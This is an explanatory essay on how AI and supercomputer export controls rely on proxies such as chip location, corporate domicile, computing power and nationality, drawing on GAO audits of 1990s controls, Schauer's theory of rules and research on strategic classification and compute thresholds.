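# AI rules based on location, ownership, computing power and nationality when use cannot be seen

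## Why rules on AI rely on facts other than use

Governments and companies restrict some uses of artificial intelligence (AI). A government may want to stop a rival state from designing weapons with AI, or from training models as capable as its own. A company may refuse to let customers run mass surveillance on its service. Regulators call what a chip, a model or an online service is actually used for its end use. Enforcers can rarely see the end use, so the rules rely on facts that are easier to check, such as the country where a chip is located or where a customer's parent company has its head office. An observable fact that stands in for an unobservable one is called a proxy. American export controls on AI chips rely largely on proxies, and so do parts of the European Union's AI Act.

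Rules of this kind block some people who mean no harm and let through some who do. Most arguments over these rules are about how often each error happens and whether that changes once people learn which facts the rules rely on.

### Why use is hard to see

AI developers train and run their models on specialised processors called AI chips, which multiply and add numbers at great speed. A model that recommends shoes and a model that picks out targets both rely on this arithmetic and can run on the same hardware. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, points out that the Pentagon's automated targeting projects use the same chips that customers rent over the internet. Inspecting a chip would not reveal its purpose. A seller also has to decide whether to sell a chip before it is put to use, and the buyer may keep it running for years on tasks nobody had foreseen.

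The use of rented chips should be easier to monitor, because a cloud operator keeps the chips in its own data centre and sells time on them over a network, which regulators call remote access. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), which draws on conversations and on the privacy policies of large and small providers, argues that an operator could probably use its billing records and basic technical data to tell a large training run from inference, the day-to-day running of a finished model, and to estimate how many operations the job took. The operator could not tell what data went into the training, or which model the customer was running, without looking directly at the customer's code or data. It can therefore know the size and type of a job without knowing its purpose, since a large training run for a shopping assistant would leave much the same records as one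 for a military planner.

Operators also choose not to look at some uses they could see. Tan reports that cloud providers generally say they do not monitor customers' work, partly to protect privacy, although they have the technical means. For example, on 6 August 2025 *The Guardian* reported that the Israeli military was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of phone calls from mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank, a use that Microsoft's standard terms forbid. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025), the company's president, Brad Smith, told staff that reviewers had examined Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents and messages, but had never opened the customer's content. Those records showed that the Israeli defence ministry was using Azure storage in the Netherlands and AI services, which matched parts of the newspaper's account.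 By 25 September Microsoft had switched off the services in question. Smith thanked the newspaper, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not get itself because of its privacy commitments.

When software runs on a customer's own equipment, the supplier does not even have billing records. In a May statement, Microsoft (2025) acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the Israeli ministry ran on clouds that other companies supplied. A developer likewise cannot see how its trained AI model is used once the model leaves its control. The model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the file can copy it and run it on suitable machines anywhere. Keeping the file in-house and selling only the model's answers does not fully solve this, because a customer can save the answers and train another model on them. This method,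 called distillation, transfers ability at much lower cost than training from scratch.

### Four facts that stand in for use

Four proxies do most of the work in AI rules:

- Physical location. Since November 2026 the United States has required a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, citing the risk of diversion, which means that the chips would move on to places the permission did not cover.
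- Corporate domicile. The same rule, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), requires a licence for chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies whose own headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of countries under arms embargo, which includes China.
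- Computing power. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a FLOP being one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers.
- Customer nationality. A US executive order of 2023, which President Trump revoked in 2025, set out to make American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained highly capable models.

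Location describes the chip, domicile and nationality describe the customer, and computing power describes the model or the hardware. None of these facts describes use. For example, a chip in Kuala Lumpur may be used to read X-rays.

### How American export controls work

Many of these rules are part of US export controls, which are laws that require a government licence to send listed goods, software or technology abroad or to certain people. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover commercial goods and some less sensitive military ones. Under BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR*, an exporter has to establish five facts about a transaction: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do.

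The exporter looks up the item on the Commerce Control List, which gives its classification number and the reason it is controlled, such as national security. The exporter then finds the destination on the Country Chart. An X in the cell for that country and reason means the sale needs a licence, unless a published exception applies. The exporter also checks the recipient against lists kept by BIS, such as the Entity List. Exports to the people and organisations on these lists may need a licence even when the item and the country would not require one. A shipping clerk can do all this without knowing anything about AI or weapons.

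BIS does forbid or restrict certain end uses, including for ordinary goods that are not on the control list. BIS (2020) warns that even low-technology consumer products may need a licence if they support a prohibited use. But these restrictions depend mainly on what the exporter knows. Under BIS guidance, if there are no "red flags", an exporter generally has no duty to "go behind" what the customer says, and may repeat the customer's account on the official forms. The exporter must not "self-blind", for example by having sales staff ask customers not to discuss what the product is for. If there is a red flag, the exporter must make inquiries, and then find an explanation, drop the sale or take the matter to BIS.

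The red flags are outward signs, such as a small bakery ordering several sophisticated lasers, a buyer offering cash for something expensive that people normally finance, or a customer wanting 120-volt equipment for a country that runs on 220 volts. These signs are also proxies, on a small scale. Even where American law regulates use directly, it depends on the customer's word and on whether anything about the customer looks strange, so a buyer with a plausible business and a rehearsed story would pass.

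### Rules that catch too much and too little

Rules outside AI can also have a gap between what they check and what they are for. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer built a general theory of rules around this gap in *Playing by the Rules* (1991) and summarised it in an article, *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991). In his account, a rule has a justification and a generalisation that serves it imperfectly. For example, the justification for a minimum driving age is that only responsible people should drive, but the law sets the age at sixteen instead of testing for responsibility. Lawmakers choose that age knowing that some fifteen-year-olds would drive well and some forty-year-olds drive terribly.

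A rule is over-inclusive when it catches harmless cases and under-inclusive when it misses dangerous ones. Schauer's example is a restaurant's "No dogs allowed" sign, which keeps out a well-behaved guide dog but, as worded, lets in bears and pigs.

A sensible doorkeeper would treat a "no dogs" sign as a rule of thumb, admitting a guide dog and turning away a bear. Schauer calls this particularistic decision-making, and the sign then has no force of its own. A rule in the strict sense is one that people follow even where it gives the wrong answer given its own purpose. Schauer defends such rules mainly as a way of allocating power, and thinks people often overstate the more familiar arguments from certainty and predictability. A police officer ordered to ticket anyone driving above fifty-five miles an hour has little discretion, while one ordered to "ensure safe driving" has a great deal,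 and drivers are at the mercy of that officer's judgement. Wrong answers in some cases therefore do not make a rule defective. As DeCew writes in a review of Schauer's book, they raise the question of whether to keep the rule or revise it.

Export licensing combines a fixed rule with an official's judgment. A proxy, such as location or computing power, settles with little room for argument who must apply for a license. An official then reviews each case and can approve the harmless ones. Dangerous buyers whom the rule misses are harder to deal with, because an official usually needs a new rule, or a new name on a list, before acting. Schauer notes that narrowing a rule to spare a harmless case seems a smaller assertion of authority than widening it to reach a case its words leave out.

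### One thousand customers

An invented example shows how large the errors can be. A chip seller has 1,000 customers, and 20 of them would put the chips to a dangerous use, but nobody can tell which 20. The regulator does know that 80% of the dangerous customers and 10% of the harmless ones have their head offices in certain listed countries, so it bans sales to any customer with a head office there.

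The rule catches 16 of the 20 harmful customers, but it also refuses 98 of the 980 harmless ones. Even though the proxy looks strong, only 16 of the rule's 114 refusals (14%) are correct.

The figure is low because dangerous customers are rare. Before anyone applies the rule, the odds that a given customer is dangerous are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. A listed head office is eight times as common among dangerous customers as among harmless ones, so it raises the odds to 8 to 49, a probability of about 14%. For half of the refusals to be right, it would have to be 49 times as common. If the rule is still to catch 16 of the 20 dangerous customers, no more than about 1.6% of the harmless ones could have a listed head office.

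Whether 14% is too low depends on the stakes. The rule turns away about six harmless customers for every dangerous one it stops, so it is worth having if a dangerous sale does more than about six times the damage of a mistaken refusal. Few people would hesitate to accept that ratio if the dangerous sale helps to build a weapon, but they might if it helps a foreign company to train a slightly better chatbot. The regulator can also reduce the harm from mistaken refusals by requiring customers with a listed head office to apply for a licence, instead of banning sales to them. Officials then have 114 files to read rather than 1,000, and the 98 harmless customers are delayed rather than refused. This only helps if officials can learn more about the applicants than where their head office is, which is difficult when they cannot see use.

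If half of the 16 dangerous customers with a listed head office move it elsewhere, the rule catches 8 and still refuses 98 harmless customers, so about 7.5% of refusals are right. Harmless customers may move too, and the table includes a version in which half of them do.

| | Dangerous customers caught | Dangerous customers missed | Harmless customers refused | Share of refusals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
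| Nobody moves | 16 | 4 | 98 | 14% |
| Half of the listed dangerous customers move | 8 | 12 | 98 | 7.5% |
| Half of the listed harmless customers move too | 8 | 12 | 49 | 14% |

The share of refusals that are correct falls only if dangerous customers are more willing to move than harmless ones. That seems likely when the chips matter more to the dangerous customers, or when harmless firms can buy something else. In both versions, the rule now misses 12 of the 20 dangerous customers.

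### What happens once people know the test

Computer scientists call the study of this kind of reaction "strategic classification", after a 2015 paper by Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues. *Strategic Classification* opens with a school that considers the number of books in a child's home when deciding whom to admit, because it has learned that children from homes with many books do better. Parents respond by buying an attic full of books that nobody reads. The paper connects this to Goodhart's law, a principle from financial policy that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

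The model has two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a test that marks each person +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). Contestant sees the test and may change its features from x to y at a cost c(x, y). Going from rejection to acceptance is worth 2, so a rejected Contestant changes its features exactly when c(x, y) is less than 2 for some y that the test accepts. Jury's score depends on whether its verdicts match what people were before they changed anything.

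A proxy in this model holds up when people would lose more by changing it than they would gain by passing the test. Books make a poor proxy because they are cheap. A link to malicious software in a spam message makes a good one because it is part of the harm, and a spammer who removed it would have no reason to send the message. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. Their classifier, which accounted for what people lose by changing a proxy, beat a standard one even when there was only a little gaming. A head office is closer to the books than to the link, at least for a small firm that can register a new company abroad. A Chinese manufacturer with fifty thousand employees would find it much harder to stop counting as Chinese.

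A rule-maker can allow for gaming in advance. If a school selects children by the number of books their parents own, and parents can afford up to fifty extra books, the school can set its bar fifty books higher and still admit the children it wanted. The drawback is that some families who would have qualified anyway now have to buy books. A regulator can do the same with computing power by setting the threshold below the level that worries it. Nationality cannot be raised or lowered in this way, and the nearest equivalent is to list more countries.

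Keeping a test secret offers limited protection against gaming. Hardt and colleagues observe that information about a test leaks, and that outsiders can often work out the test from its decisions. People also keep adjusting to a test they cannot see, according to *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025). Export rules have to be public anyway, because exporters apply them to their own sales.

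Some of the adjusting is legal. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) describes "avoision", conduct that keeps to the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and mutagenic chemicals to get plants with similar qualities that did not legally count as genetically modified. Chrysler designed a 2001 vehicle to fall under the lighter American environmental rules for "light trucks". Because light trucks faced an import tax, the company imported the vehicles as passenger cars and then removed the rear seats.

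Other customers hide the fact that the rule depends on. Tan lists shell companies that obscure who owns a customer, private networks that mask where it is connecting from, and training runs split across several data centres to disguise their total size. Better checking helps against this, but not in the cases of the seeds and the Chrysler, where everything an inspector would find is true.

### Five questions to ask of a proxy

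In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) asked what makes the amount of computation in a training run usable as a trigger for regulation. They name several features, including that it tracks risk, is hard to circumvent, can be verified by outsiders and tracks what a developer can afford. Much the same considerations apply to any proxy, and combined with the work on gaming they give five questions.

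1. How strongly does the proxy go with the risk? In the invented example a listed head office was eight times as common among the dangerous, and even that left most refusals wrong. Real regulators seldom have such a number, because they would need to know who the dangerous customers were.
2. What does it cost a dangerous party to change it? Heim and Koessler argue that a developer who cuts its training compute to get under a limit will generally end up with a weaker model, so that the escape removes some of the danger. Changing a registered address removes none.
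3. Can the regulator check it? A cloud operator can estimate the size of a training run from data it already holds. Finding the real owner behind a chain of shell companies takes an investigator.
4. How fast does it go out of date? Developers keep learning to get the same ability out of less computation, so a fixed limit gradually comes to mean something else. Countries and owners change more slowly, though a customer can learn its way around a rule about either.
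5. What does it cost the harmless? A high compute limit touches only developers who can afford enormous training runs. A nationality rule falls on a graduate student as heavily as on a state laboratory.

A proxy that does well on one criterion often does badly on another. Heim and Koessler accept that estimates of a model's risk, or tests of its abilities, would track the danger better than training compute does, but these measures are much harder to obtain and are not yet available early enough for a first screen. There is also no agreed measure of risk to use instead, because no major regulatory framework has defined "acceptable risk" in measurable terms, according to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026). Heim and Koessler would therefore use training compute only to identify models that deserve a closer look, and would generally let later evaluations determine what developers must do.

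## Supercomputer exports in the 1990s: inspectors could find the machine but not its use

In the 1990s the United States relied on two proxies, the speed of the machine and the country of the buyer, to keep fast computers out of foreign weapons laboratories. Weapons designers used such computers to simulate nuclear blasts, and forecasters used them to predict the weather. Between 1998 and 2008 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined these controls and their successors in a series of reports, most of them titled *Export Controls*. The reports describe in detail what officials could learn about a machine after it left the country.

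### Four tiers and a speed limit

Officials rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS, though a given program might run much slower than the rating. A 350-megahertz Pentium II, an ordinary personal computer of the late 1990s, was rated at about 408 MTOPS. In 1992 the Commerce Department required a licence to export any computer rated above 195 MTOPS, and in 1994 it raised the threshold to 1,500, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006).

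In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted the world's countries into four tiers. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) sets out the scheme:

| Tier | Countries | When an exporter needed a licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28, including Western Europe, Japan, Canada and Australia | Never, though exporters kept records |
| 2 | 106, including Latin America, South Korea and South Africa | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
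| 3 | 50, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel | Above 2,000 MTOPS for military or weapons-related buyers and uses; above 7,000 for civilian buyers |
| 4 | Iraq, Iran, Libya, North Korea, Cuba, Sudan and Syria | Almost always, with a presumption that the answer would be no |

A country's tier depended on six criteria, including its weapons programmes, the quality of its own export controls and its relations with Washington. Tier 3 was the only tier where the limit also depended on the buyer. For example, a university in Beijing could buy a 5,000-MTOPS machine without a licence, but a Chinese army institute could not.

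### The seller had to judge the buyer

For computers between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS going to tier 3 countries, the need for a licence depended on whether the buyer was civilian, and the 1996 rule left that judgement to the exporter. Commerce published a list of warning signs and invited companies to call if they were in doubt. The number of licences it issued for fast computers fell from 395 in fiscal 1995 to 42 in fiscal 1997, although GAO cautioned that the new rule might not explain the whole drop. From January 1996 to September 1997, American companies sent 77 of these machines to China and 19 to India, all without individual licences.

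Officials and people in the industry told GAO that companies could not reliably tell a civilian buyer from a military one in some tier 3 countries, especially China. Sometimes only the US government had the information to tell them apart. Companies also did not always know who the final buyer was. One company submitted statements to the government from its resellers instead of from the people who would run the machines, and for several sales it listed the computer's end use as "resale".

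In one of two cases that alarmed Congress in this period, Russia obtained IBM computers and installed them at Sarov, where Soviet scientists had designed the hydrogen bomb. Washington had several times refused to let Russia buy American computers for nuclear work. GAO counts seventeen machines, and McLoughlin and Fergusson count sixteen. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty in July 1998 and paid the maximum fine of $8.5 million. After two years of negotiation, Russia agreed to move the computers from the weapons laboratory to a new commercial computing centre, also in Sarov.

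In the other case, a Sun Microsystems computer turned up at a weapons research institute that the Chinese army ran in Changsha. A Sun distributor in Hong Kong had allegedly sold it there in 1997 without a licence. Hong Kong was in tier 2, where any kind of buyer could have a computer of up to 10,000 MTOPS, so a machine could legally reach Hong Kong under a much looser limit than the one for the Chinese army. The computer went back to the United States that November.

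### Ten days' notice, then a visit

Congress reacted in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 1998, which became law on 18 November 1997. The act required exporters to notify Commerce before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a civilian buyer in tier 3. Commerce passed the notice to the Defense, State and Energy Departments and to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. If any agency objected in writing within ten days, the exporter had to apply for a licence. The act also required Commerce to visit every computer above 2,000 MTOPS that reached a tier 3 country, whether or not it had needed a licence.

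GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) tracked the first 938 notices, from February 1998 to March 1999. The agencies let 828 sales go ahead without a licence, returned 9 notices as incomplete and objected to 101. Commerce handled those 101 as licence applications. It approved 16, refused 6 and returned 79 without a decision, which in practice blocked the sales. Some of the exporters whose applications were returned withdrew and shipped machines just below 2,000 MTOPS instead.

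The arms control agency raised 59 objections. It directed 29 of them at telecommunications buyers in China because it considered that industry close to the Chinese military. Since officials could not see how a buyer would use the computer, they relied on another proxy, the buyer's industry, which would have led them to stop honest telephone companies as well as dishonest ones.

Nine objections concerned buyers who had already received a fast computer under the old rule, when companies screened buyers themselves. GAO took this as a sign that government review was catching suspect buyers whom companies had missed. Commerce replied that the nine made up only 2.61% of the earlier unlicensed exports. The evidence is weaker than GAO suggested. Four of the nine buyers were in India, and the agencies objected to them because of sanctions imposed after India's nuclear tests in May 1998, so their earlier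 purchases might have looked harmless to anyone at the time.

### What an inspector could see

The visits, which officials call post-shipment verifications, went slowly. In the year after the act became law, American companies exported 390 computers that it covered. When Commerce reported to Congress, it had checked 104 of them (27%), including about half of those outside China but only 1 of the 191 in China.

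The Chinese government refused all such visits, citing sovereignty, until it reached an arrangement with the United States in June 1998. It would not allow checks on the 105 machines that had arrived before then. Another 82 arrived later without the Chinese end-user certificate that the arrangement required. American rules did not yet make exporters obtain one. Three requests for checks were pending, and the Commerce Department thought it futile to pursue checks on the other machines.

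The arrangement gave Washington little power to inspect. Harold Johnson of the GAO described its terms to a Senate committee in testimony also titled *Export Controls* (2000). China treated American requests as non-binding, insisted that one of its own ministries conduct any check, and let American diplomats attend only by invitation. It allowed no checks once a computer had been in the country for six months.

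When inspectors did get in, Commerce instructed them in its guidelines to record the serial number and address, look for signs of an upgrade, and ask whether anyone had remote access to the machine and for what purpose. They were also to note whether security seemed too strict for a commercial office, and whether anything suggested military ownership or weapons work. Commerce rated all 104 completed visits as favourable, which meant that someone had seen the computer and found nothing inconsistent with the terms of sale.

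One visit that Commerce had not yet completed turned up signs that a distributor had resold two computers to a military user, and Commerce opened an investigation. A visit can catch this sort of violation because the machine is missing from its documented location, which an inspector can see without any knowledge of computing.

GAO concluded in 1998 that visits to exported computers, as Commerce usually conducted them, established where a computer was but did not verify how it was used. Officials at the Energy Department's weapons laboratories, who ran such machines themselves, told the auditors that hiding a computer's use was easy and that the visiting officials were not trained to detect it. A buyer who carefully hid misuse could therefore receive the same favourable rating as an honest one.

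Experts could in principle have checked how a machine was used by examining its internal data, though this would have been quite intrusive and carried some cost. Some licences already let the government or the exporter inspect logs, visit at short notice or monitor the computer remotely. Commerce officials told GAO that they might have reviewed logs in the past but no longer did, had never made a short-notice visit and did no remote monitoring. They considered these safeguards the exporter's responsibility.

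### What the visits were still worth

GAO accepted that the visits detected machines that had been moved and discouraged people from moving them. Commerce objected mainly to having to visit every machine. In 1999 it complained that the act took its agents away from investigations, and it predicted that complete coverage would soon be impossible because computers were getting faster and cheaper. GAO replied that Commerce could not name a case that had suffered and had no analysis showing when complete coverage would become impossible. The prediction proved fairly accurate. By January 2002 Commerce had a backlog of about 700 inspections, some for computers that were no longer fast enough to be controlled.

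Commerce gave its fullest defence of these visits in a letter of December 2003, reprinted in GAO's *Export Controls* (2004). It argued that a visit confirms that an item reached the stated buyer for the stated purpose "at one point in time", but cannot guarantee what happens afterwards. It added that visits also inform later decisions, since a buyer found to do only military work will not get the next licence, and a buyer who refuses a visit may go on a public list that warns other exporters. Commerce cited a recent application that it had refused because an earlier visit had shown the buyer illegally diverting crime-control equipment to China.

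The auditors doubted how often this happened. Commerce officials had told them that visits mattered less in licensing than tips from industry and information from other agencies, and that no closed enforcement case had begun with a visit. Still, the letter's point is fair. If a visit tests whether the buyer was honest about the machine's location, it can improve the government's guesses about that buyer even though it reveals little about the computation.

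### The speed limit goes out of date

Meanwhile the speed limit itself was moving. The administration raised it for tier 3 five times in six years:

| Announced | Civilian buyers in tier 3 (MTOPS) | Military buyers in tier 3 (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
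| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The civilian limit grew about 27 times, doubling roughly every fifteen months. The separate limit for military buyers was dropped in 2000, so exporters no longer had to determine whether a buyer was military, which they had found very hard to do.

The limits rose because ordinary processors got faster. The figure of 190,000 came from a popular server design with 32 Intel Itanium chips, each rated at 6,500 MTOPS. The Bush administration told Congress that such systems would flood the market in early 2002, IT World Canada reported, and it reasoned that other countries would supply them if American companies could not. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. Under the 1996 limits, a company would have needed a licence to sell many of these models to a primary school in Egypt.

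Raising the limit did nothing about buyers who could combine machines. A user could buy a computer below the limit and later add processors without the seller's knowledge, or link many small computers into a cluster that worked on one problem. The software for clusters was free on the internet. In December 2000 GAO's *Export Controls* called the system of controlling individual machines ineffective because a country of concern could build a cluster from computers that needed no licence. Heim and Koessler's developer ends up with a weaker model by staying under a compute limit, but a laboratory that built a cluster gave up little, because on problems that divide into parallel parts it could reach the speed that the limit was supposed to deny it.

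Clusters did not replace fast machines for every purpose, because buyers still needed application software and some problems are hard to split among several computers. When GAO asked in 1998 for cases in which countries of concern had secretly upgraded American computers past the limit, the agencies had none. A House committee chaired by Christopher Cox reported in 1999 that Chinese users were already clustering lower-end machines.

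### Which speeds mattered for which weapons

*Building on the Basics*, a 1995 study by Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart of Stanford University for the Commerce and Defense Departments, made the main case for higher limits. It concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already impossible to control and that machines of 7,000 MTOPS would be by 1997. Small, cheap computers sold in large numbers through resellers are hard to track, and after about two years on the market, the first owners replace them and the maker no longer knows where they are. The study argued that trying to control such machines would burden an important industry and make the remaining controls less credible. Manufacturers added that foreign sales paid for the research that kept American computers ahead.

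GAO accepted that technology was making control harder, but it found no data behind the study's numbers. The study put the number at which units become hard to track anywhere between 200 and several thousand, and it never estimated what tracking would cost. Officials also could not explain to GAO why they had set the military limit at 2,000 MTOPS when their own study had concluded that anything below 4,000 was uncontrollable.

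The claim about lost sales also seemed weak in 1998. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), a companion report from the same month, found three Japanese companies competing with American ones worldwide and one German company with a handful of tier 3 sales. No American exporter could name a tier 3 sale it had lost to a foreign maker. The Commerce Department called this way of measuring availability a Cold War concept and pointed to the huge number of computers already in use everywhere. By 2000 Johnson conceded that foreign buyers could increasingly build their own machines because most American processors could be exported freely, though the parts came mostly from American companies.

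GAO's more serious criticism was that the government had set the limit without identifying how countries of concern might use fast computers in their military programmes, or at what speeds, except for nuclear weapons. Commerce said computing power was secondary for many military purposes, but the Defense Department treated it as essential to modern warfare in its list of critical technologies. When GAO asked for the research behind Commerce's view, Commerce could cite only the Stanford study.

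The limited evidence of how much computing power military work needed came mostly from American practice. Designers of the Joint Strike Fighter had used 4,000 to 6,000 MTOPS, simulations of nuclear blasts took roughly 10,500 to 21,000, and one submarine design project used a 21,000-MTOPS machine. Yet the F-22 fighter was designed on a Cray computer of 958 MTOPS. These figures reflect the machines American engineers had at the time, and engineers willing to wait longer might do the same work on slower ones.

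The only study of foreign users, which the Energy Department finished in June 1998, suggests that a computer's speed was only a rough guide to its risk, which also depended on the country using it. The study concluded that a country's data from real nuclear tests mattered more than its computers. China stood to gain most from faster machines, especially under a ban on testing. India and Pakistan could make better use of computers in the range of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS than they could before their tests that May, which gave them data to work with. A country starting from nothing could build only crude weapons, for which a personal computer was enough.

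In his July 1999 report to Congress, the President acknowledged that computers in the newly decontrolled range had significant military uses, including the design of advanced aircraft and of sensors for hunting submarines. He said they would have needed controls if they had not been so widely available. The limit now marked which machines were still uncommon enough to track. Setting a limit this way is defensible, because an unenforceable limit delays honest sellers and stops few others. But a government that does not know which speeds matter for military work cannot tell what it gives up each time it raises the limit.

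Johnson left open whether a proper analysis would favour tighter rules. He told the Senate it might show that the real dangers lay above the existing limits, that the country should worry less about a rival's absolute computing speed than about whether American forces stayed ahead, or that MTOPS was the wrong measure.

In 2000 and 2001, GAO, the Defense Science Board and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, all recommended dropping MTOPS. They objected that it ignored how quickly a computer fetches data from memory and how well its processors are connected, and could not describe a cluster. Its defenders thought an imperfect common measure was better than none. President Clinton said in January 2001 that he favoured ending these controls because they lacked a meaningful standard, but the 1998 act required him to keep them. In May 2003 the House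 voted 217 to 207 against repealing the act's provisions.

In December 2005 the countries that coordinate export controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed on a new rating, adjusted peak performance. It still measured a computer's speed, using a weighted figure for high-precision arithmetic. In June 2006 the renamed Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that the President's latest justification for the threshold still fell short of what the 1998 act required. Modern controls on AI chips also combine a speed rating with a list of destinations, and the old rule survives beside them. In July 2026 the federal regulations on *High performance computers* still required exporters to report each shipment above the limit to a tier 3 country.

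### Later checks and trusted buyers

Commerce also visited buyers of other dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, with no better results. In fiscal years 2000 to 2002 it approved 7,680 licences for what GAO classed as countries of concern, and completed visits for 428 of them, about 6%. Nearly all the licences carried conditions on how the buyer could use the goods, but only 5 of the 25 companies that GAO's auditors visited or spoke to had a copy of them.

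Agents rated 62 of the 428 visits favourable although no one had seen the item. In Russia, they accepted a company's word about thermal imaging cameras, which can be used to inspect power lines or watch troop movements, because all but one of the cameras were away on demonstrations. Commerce agreed that such visits should not have counted as favourable and said that new procedures already ruled this out. More than three-quarters of the agents who answered GAO's survey had no training in electronics, telecommunications or several other fields that together made up 89% of the visits.

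The Validated End-User programme, introduced in June 2007, focused on the buyer's record. Chinese companies that passed an American review could receive certain controlled goods, including chipmaking equipment, without a licence for each shipment. They had to use the goods only for civilian purposes, keep records to show this, and accept visits. Commerce hoped to spend the time it saved on buyers it knew less about.

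GAO's *Export Controls* (2008) found that the United States had no agreement with China on visits under the programme and no set procedure for conducting them. In October 2007 China had forbidden its companies to host foreign export-control inspectors without government permission. The programme had also done little for trade, since by June 2008 only one of the three companies approved for chip-making equipment had received any through it. GAO recommended suspending the programme in China until the agreement and procedure were in place. Commerce disagreed, arguing that a 2004 understanding with China already covered such visits.

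## AI chips controlled by destination country

American controls on AI chips use the same two proxies as the old supercomputer controls: the speed of the hardware and its destination country. In October 2022 BIS began requiring a licence to send the fastest AI chips to China. It has since revised the rule repeatedly, sometimes to cover more chips or countries and sometimes to let more chips through.

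### How exporters rate a chip

Exporters rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its theoretical peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. For example, the H200, a chip from the American company Nvidia, can do about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 990 × 16, or roughly 15,800. On 8-bit numbers the H200 does twice as many operations a second, and 1,980 × 8 gives the same TPP, so a maker can't change the rating by quoting the shorter format.

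Since November 2023, a data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more has needed a licence for export to the restricted countries, and the H200's TPP is more than three times that. Some slower chips need one too if they pack a lot of processing into a small area of silicon. Otherwise a buyer could get round the limit by combining many small chips, much as laboratories in the 1990s could link computers that needed no licence.

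The 2022 rule also considered how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, and it covered only chips that were fast in both respects. Nvidia slowed the links on two of its best chips and sold them in China as the A800 and H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. In October 2023 BIS dropped link speed from the test as part of changes it presented as closing loopholes, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. The new limit also covered the GeForce RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, and Nvidia released a slightly slower version for Chinese players.

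Nvidia then designed the H20, whose TPP of just under 2,400 kept it below the new limits. TPP does not measure memory, and the H20's memory was faster than that of the H100, a more powerful chip that Nvidia could not sell in China. Memory speed often determines how fast a trained model can answer users, because the model has to read its weights from memory for each new piece of text it produces. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence as well.

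All of these sales were legal when Nvidia began them. In the school example from Hardt and colleagues, parents bought the books, but with AI chips the seller made the adjustments and the buyers had nothing to hide.

### Country groups and the AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security sorts countries into lettered groups. Its October 2023 revision, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), required exporters to get a licence to send AI chips to most countries in Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which cover national security concerns, missile technology and arms embargoes. Together these groups include China, Russia, much of Central Asia and most of the Middle East. Officials reviewed applications for Group D:5 and Macau with a presumption of denial. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil were in none of the three groups, so exporters needed no licence for most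 buyers there, but they did need one if the buyer had a Chinese parent company.

In its last week in office, the Biden administration published a much broader scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule of 15 January 2025. It put every country in one of three tiers, as the 1996 supercomputer rules had sorted them into four:

- Eighteen allies, including Japan, Germany, Britain and Taiwan, could go on buying almost freely.
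- Macau and the countries of Group D:5 faced a presumption of refusal.
- All other countries, including Switzerland, Poland, India, Israel and Singapore, needed licences and had a national cap.

The cap was 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H200s. Orders of up to about 1,700 H200s did not count against it. The rule also controlled the export of some model weights.

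The advantage of a cap over a licence requirement alone is that it limits how many chips can leak out through a country such as Singapore, even if officials cannot tell which buyers there are dishonest. But it also limits how many chips honest buyers can get, and some of the countries in the middle tier were close American partners.

The caps never took effect. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Industry and allied governments protested, and that May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write another. The text stayed in the regulations, and Morrison Foerster describes continuing confusion about which parts still applied, since some restated earlier BIS guidance. BIS formally removed most of the text in November 2026.

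### Case-by-case review for China

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened a rule written to restrict China. It replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for some chips exported from the United States to buyers in China and Macau. A chip qualifies if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

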